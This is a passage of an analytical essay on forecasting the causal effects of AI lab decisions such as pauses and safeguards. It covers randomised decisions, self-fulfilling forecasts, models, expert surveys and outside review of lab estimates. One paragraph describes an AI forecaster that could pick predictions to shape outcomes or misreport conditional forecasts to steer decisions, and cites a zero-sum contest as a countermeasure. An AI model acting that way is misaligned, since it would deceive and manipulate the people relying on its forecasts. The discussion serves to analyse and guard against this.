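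FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by limiting the kind of decision it asks about. A particular person must be deciding soon, she must supply the context, and the decision must be hard to undo. Releasing model weights fits these conditions fairly well, but a pause fits them badly because a lab can end it the next month. The company tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, and not to assume that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. FutureSearch has a track record for its ordinary forecasts, but it bases its confidence in the causal ones on reading the forecaster's reasoning. Causal forecasts are hard to check against events because only one of the options happens.

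A lab could also make some decisions at random. If it used a random number generator to decide whether to pause, the warning sign would be equally common whether it paused or continued. The forecast risk of catastrophe, conditional on a random choice, would be 10 percent if it paused and 18 percent if it continued. But if the lab would otherwise always pause, a 5 percent chance of continuing would add 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

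Hanson suggests a less disruptive version: cancel about 5 percent of the changes that a decision maker would otherwise have made. A reader asked whether the market would then have to be conditional on the decision being random, and in the warning-sign case it would. If the lab cancelled one pause in 20, the ordinary forecast for continuing would rise only from 11.1 to 11.5 percent. A forecast for the cancelled pauses alone would be 38 percent, compared with 22 percent for the pauses that went ahead. That comparison correctly shows that pausing helps in the cases where the lab would choose it.

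Randomising is easier when decisions are small and frequent. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether scientific results will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Each study might have a 5 percent chance of being repeated, with the payoffs multiplied by 20. A lab rarely decides whether to pause, but it could randomise the order in which it publishes safety techniques and see whether rivals adopt the early ones sooner. That would measure its influence on practices that are easy to adopt, but not on whether rivals would stop training.

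The remaining remedy is to model the common cause, as the warning-sign table does. An analyst estimates how likely the sign is and how dangerous each act would be with and without it, then averages the two danger estimates for each act, using the same weights for both acts. She can do this without knowing whether the sign has appeared, but she has to know that it matters. If she leaves out a second common cause, her answer may still be wrong.

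### Forecasts that change their own subject

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, explains that the change may make the forecast inaccurate or fulfill it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them.

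*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50 percent, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50 percent therefore prevents the outbreak and a lower one allows it, so no single forecast can be correct. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two forecasts, a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it.

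Boeken and colleagues show that this solution works if the forecast affects the outcome only through people's response, and the response and the outcome have no hidden common cause. A warning sign that leads a lab to pause would violate the second condition. Conditional forecasts can therefore solve performative prediction but still be misleading about what a pause would do.

Self-fulfilling forecasts may be a bigger worry in an AI race. Suppose two labs are in the shared-disaster game, where each does best by matching the other, and both trust the same forecaster. The chance that both slow down is 80 percent if she predicts a slowdown and 20 percent if she predicts a race. Putting the chance of a slowdown at either 80 or 20 percent would therefore be correct, but the labs would be much better off if she published the 80 percent forecast. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find predictions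 that match outcomes on average, however people react, but he also shows that such predictions can be undesirable. American officials who say that China will race whatever happens may be helping to make that true.

An AI forecaster could exploit this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how a system that chooses predictions to maximize its expected score could account for how each one would change the outcome. Asking for forecasts conditional on each act removes that opportunity, but the system, like the expert who disparages developer B, could still misreport some of them to influence which act people choose. To prevent this, the paper proposes making several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest.

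### Models, past episodes and experts

A structural model represents how an act produces its results, so an analyst can change the act, leave the rest of the model alone and recalculate. This gives a causal estimate, but the equations may be wrong. In November 2026, an estimate from the evaluation organisation METR surprised the AI Futures Project, whose modelling is the basis for estimates of how much time Anthropic's waiting periods would gain. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

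An analyst estimates the effect of a waiting period by comparing two runs of the same forecasting model, and some errors cancel out because they affect both runs. An error in how much each new AI model speeds up research may not cancel out, because a wait causes a longer delay when that speedup is larger. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they don't show whether one lab's restraint would lead others to slow down.

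Past episodes can provide evidence about how rivals react. *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimates a policy's effect by forecasting what would have happened without it and comparing that with what did happen. The forecasts need not be very accurate, as long as they are unbiased. An analyst could project how quickly Anthropic's rivals would have trained new models if it had not announced its six-week delay, then compare the projection with what they do in 2027. But an unexpected event that affected every lab, such as another breach like the one at Hugging Face, would spoil the comparison. There are also too few leading labs for forecast errors to average out. Finally, rivals that ignored a six-week delay might still respond to a six-month pause.

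Experts can combine these kinds of evidence in their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave 10 percent by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. Experts explained that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, so some of the gap is an effect of speed. But rapid progress might also be a sign of weak regulation or fierce competition, which would be dangerous even if progress were slow, so speed may not explain the whole gap.

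Suppose a pause lowered the chance of rapid progress by 5 percentage points. The pause would reduce the risk by 0.4 points if the whole 8-point gap is causal, and by 0.2 points if only half of it is. The lab would need another source for the 5-point estimate.

Questions about safeguards can come closer to what a lab needs when experts consider the same capability with and without the safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their models harder to misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts were worse at predicting the capabilities. Most expected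 AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

The record of conditional forecasts is also discouraging. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* examines predictions made in 2020 about how the United States would fare depending on who won the presidential election. Forecasters expected the country to rank about 20th in the World Happiness Report in 2022 if Trump won and 18th if he didn't. Trump lost and the country ranked 15th, so the error was about twice the gap between the two forecasts. For Covid deaths, the error was about 13 times the gap. New variants of the virus might have caused a similar error under either president, so the predicted gap could still have been right, but the result gives little reason to trust it.

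More evidence may not settle these disagreements soon. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 from people worried about AI and from sceptics. The forecasts of the median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points. Among the project's questions that will be answered by 2030, the answer to one of the most informative should narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

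### When no number is credible

A decision maker who doesn't trust any single estimate can still compare the plausible ones with the break-even probability. In the lone-pause example, where rivals have a 10 percent chance of pausing if the lab continues, the lab should pause if doing so raises that chance above about 16.5 percent. If all the plausible estimates are above 20 percent, the lab should pause whichever one is right.

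The choice is harder if the credible estimates run from 10 to 30 percent. In the next table, an act's regret is how much riskier it turns out to be than the other act.

| Act | Risk if the chance is 10% | Risk if it is 30% | Highest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 19.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 2.3 points |
| Pause | 20.3% | 16.9% | 20.3% | 1.1 points |

Maxmin expected utility judges each act by the probabilities that make it look worst, and here it favours continuing. Minimising the largest regret favours pausing instead. Both rules are supposed to be cautious, but they disagree even with the same range of probabilities. Their recommendations also depend on the ends of that range. If the lowest credible estimate were 17 percent instead of 10, the highest risk from pausing would be 19.1 percent, and both rules would favour pausing.

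Baccelli notes that maxmin can be described as a rule with act-dependent probabilities, because it evaluates each act by that act's own worst case. In this example, the lab would evaluate a pause as if it had no influence on rivals, which is a strong assumption to make for the sake of caution.

A lab can also look for a strategy that does reasonably well in many different models. With the earlier figures, Irving's short trial pause is safer than continuing even if rivals ignore it. The lab can then choose without judging its influence on rivals, though it has to judge what it would lose by falling behind.

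Testing a strategy against scenarios can hide a judgement in the same way. The think tank CFG wrote its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* scenarios to help policymakers deal with conflicting reports about AI, and prioritised the ones most relevant to policy. Such scenarios can reveal problems a planner has overlooked. But a lab that counts the scenarios in which its strategy does well is treating them all as equally likely, whatever strategy it chooses. Entering the race might go well in four of five scenarios but make the fifth much more likely.

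### Convenient estimates and outside review

Because these estimates are so uncertain, a lab can often find one that supports what it already wants to do. Suppose it asks five analysts how many percentage points its pause would add to the chance that rivals pause, and they answer 2, 4, 7, 9 and 13. The average is 7, just above the 6.5 points needed to justify pausing. Without anyone lying, a lab that would rather continue can cite the 4 as a conservative estimate.

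A lab that wants to build powerful AI will usually be inclined to think that rivals would copy its safety practices but would not speed up because of its research or stop because it paused. Anthropic has argued both that it can lead a race to the top and that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Both claims can be true, but Anthropic should explain how much influence over rivals it assumes in each case. Its critics can make the opposite mistake by assuming that rivals copy its speed but not its precautions.

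Outside reviewers can't observe what would have happened if the lab had chosen differently, but they can check whether it wrote down its estimate before deciding, which other estimates it rejected, and whether it assumed similar influence in similar cases. They can also check whether the forecasters had seen the test results that led to the decision. If rivals pause after the lab does, reviewers can examine when those rivals made their plans, which may show whether they were responding to the lab's pause or to the same alarming evidence.

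Reviewers can also test predictions about events that do happen. For example, a lab that expects its pause to influence rivals could predict that at least one will announce a delay within 60 days. *Conditional trees* describes a way to find questions for such tests. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three skilled general forecasters, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views about AI risk. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is another kind of outside check. Its range was wide, but it still led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts.

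Before the lab collects its estimates, reviewers could also ask it how much influence on rivals would persuade it to pause. If it says 7 percentage points and the estimates average 9, it will have to explain in public why it is continuing.
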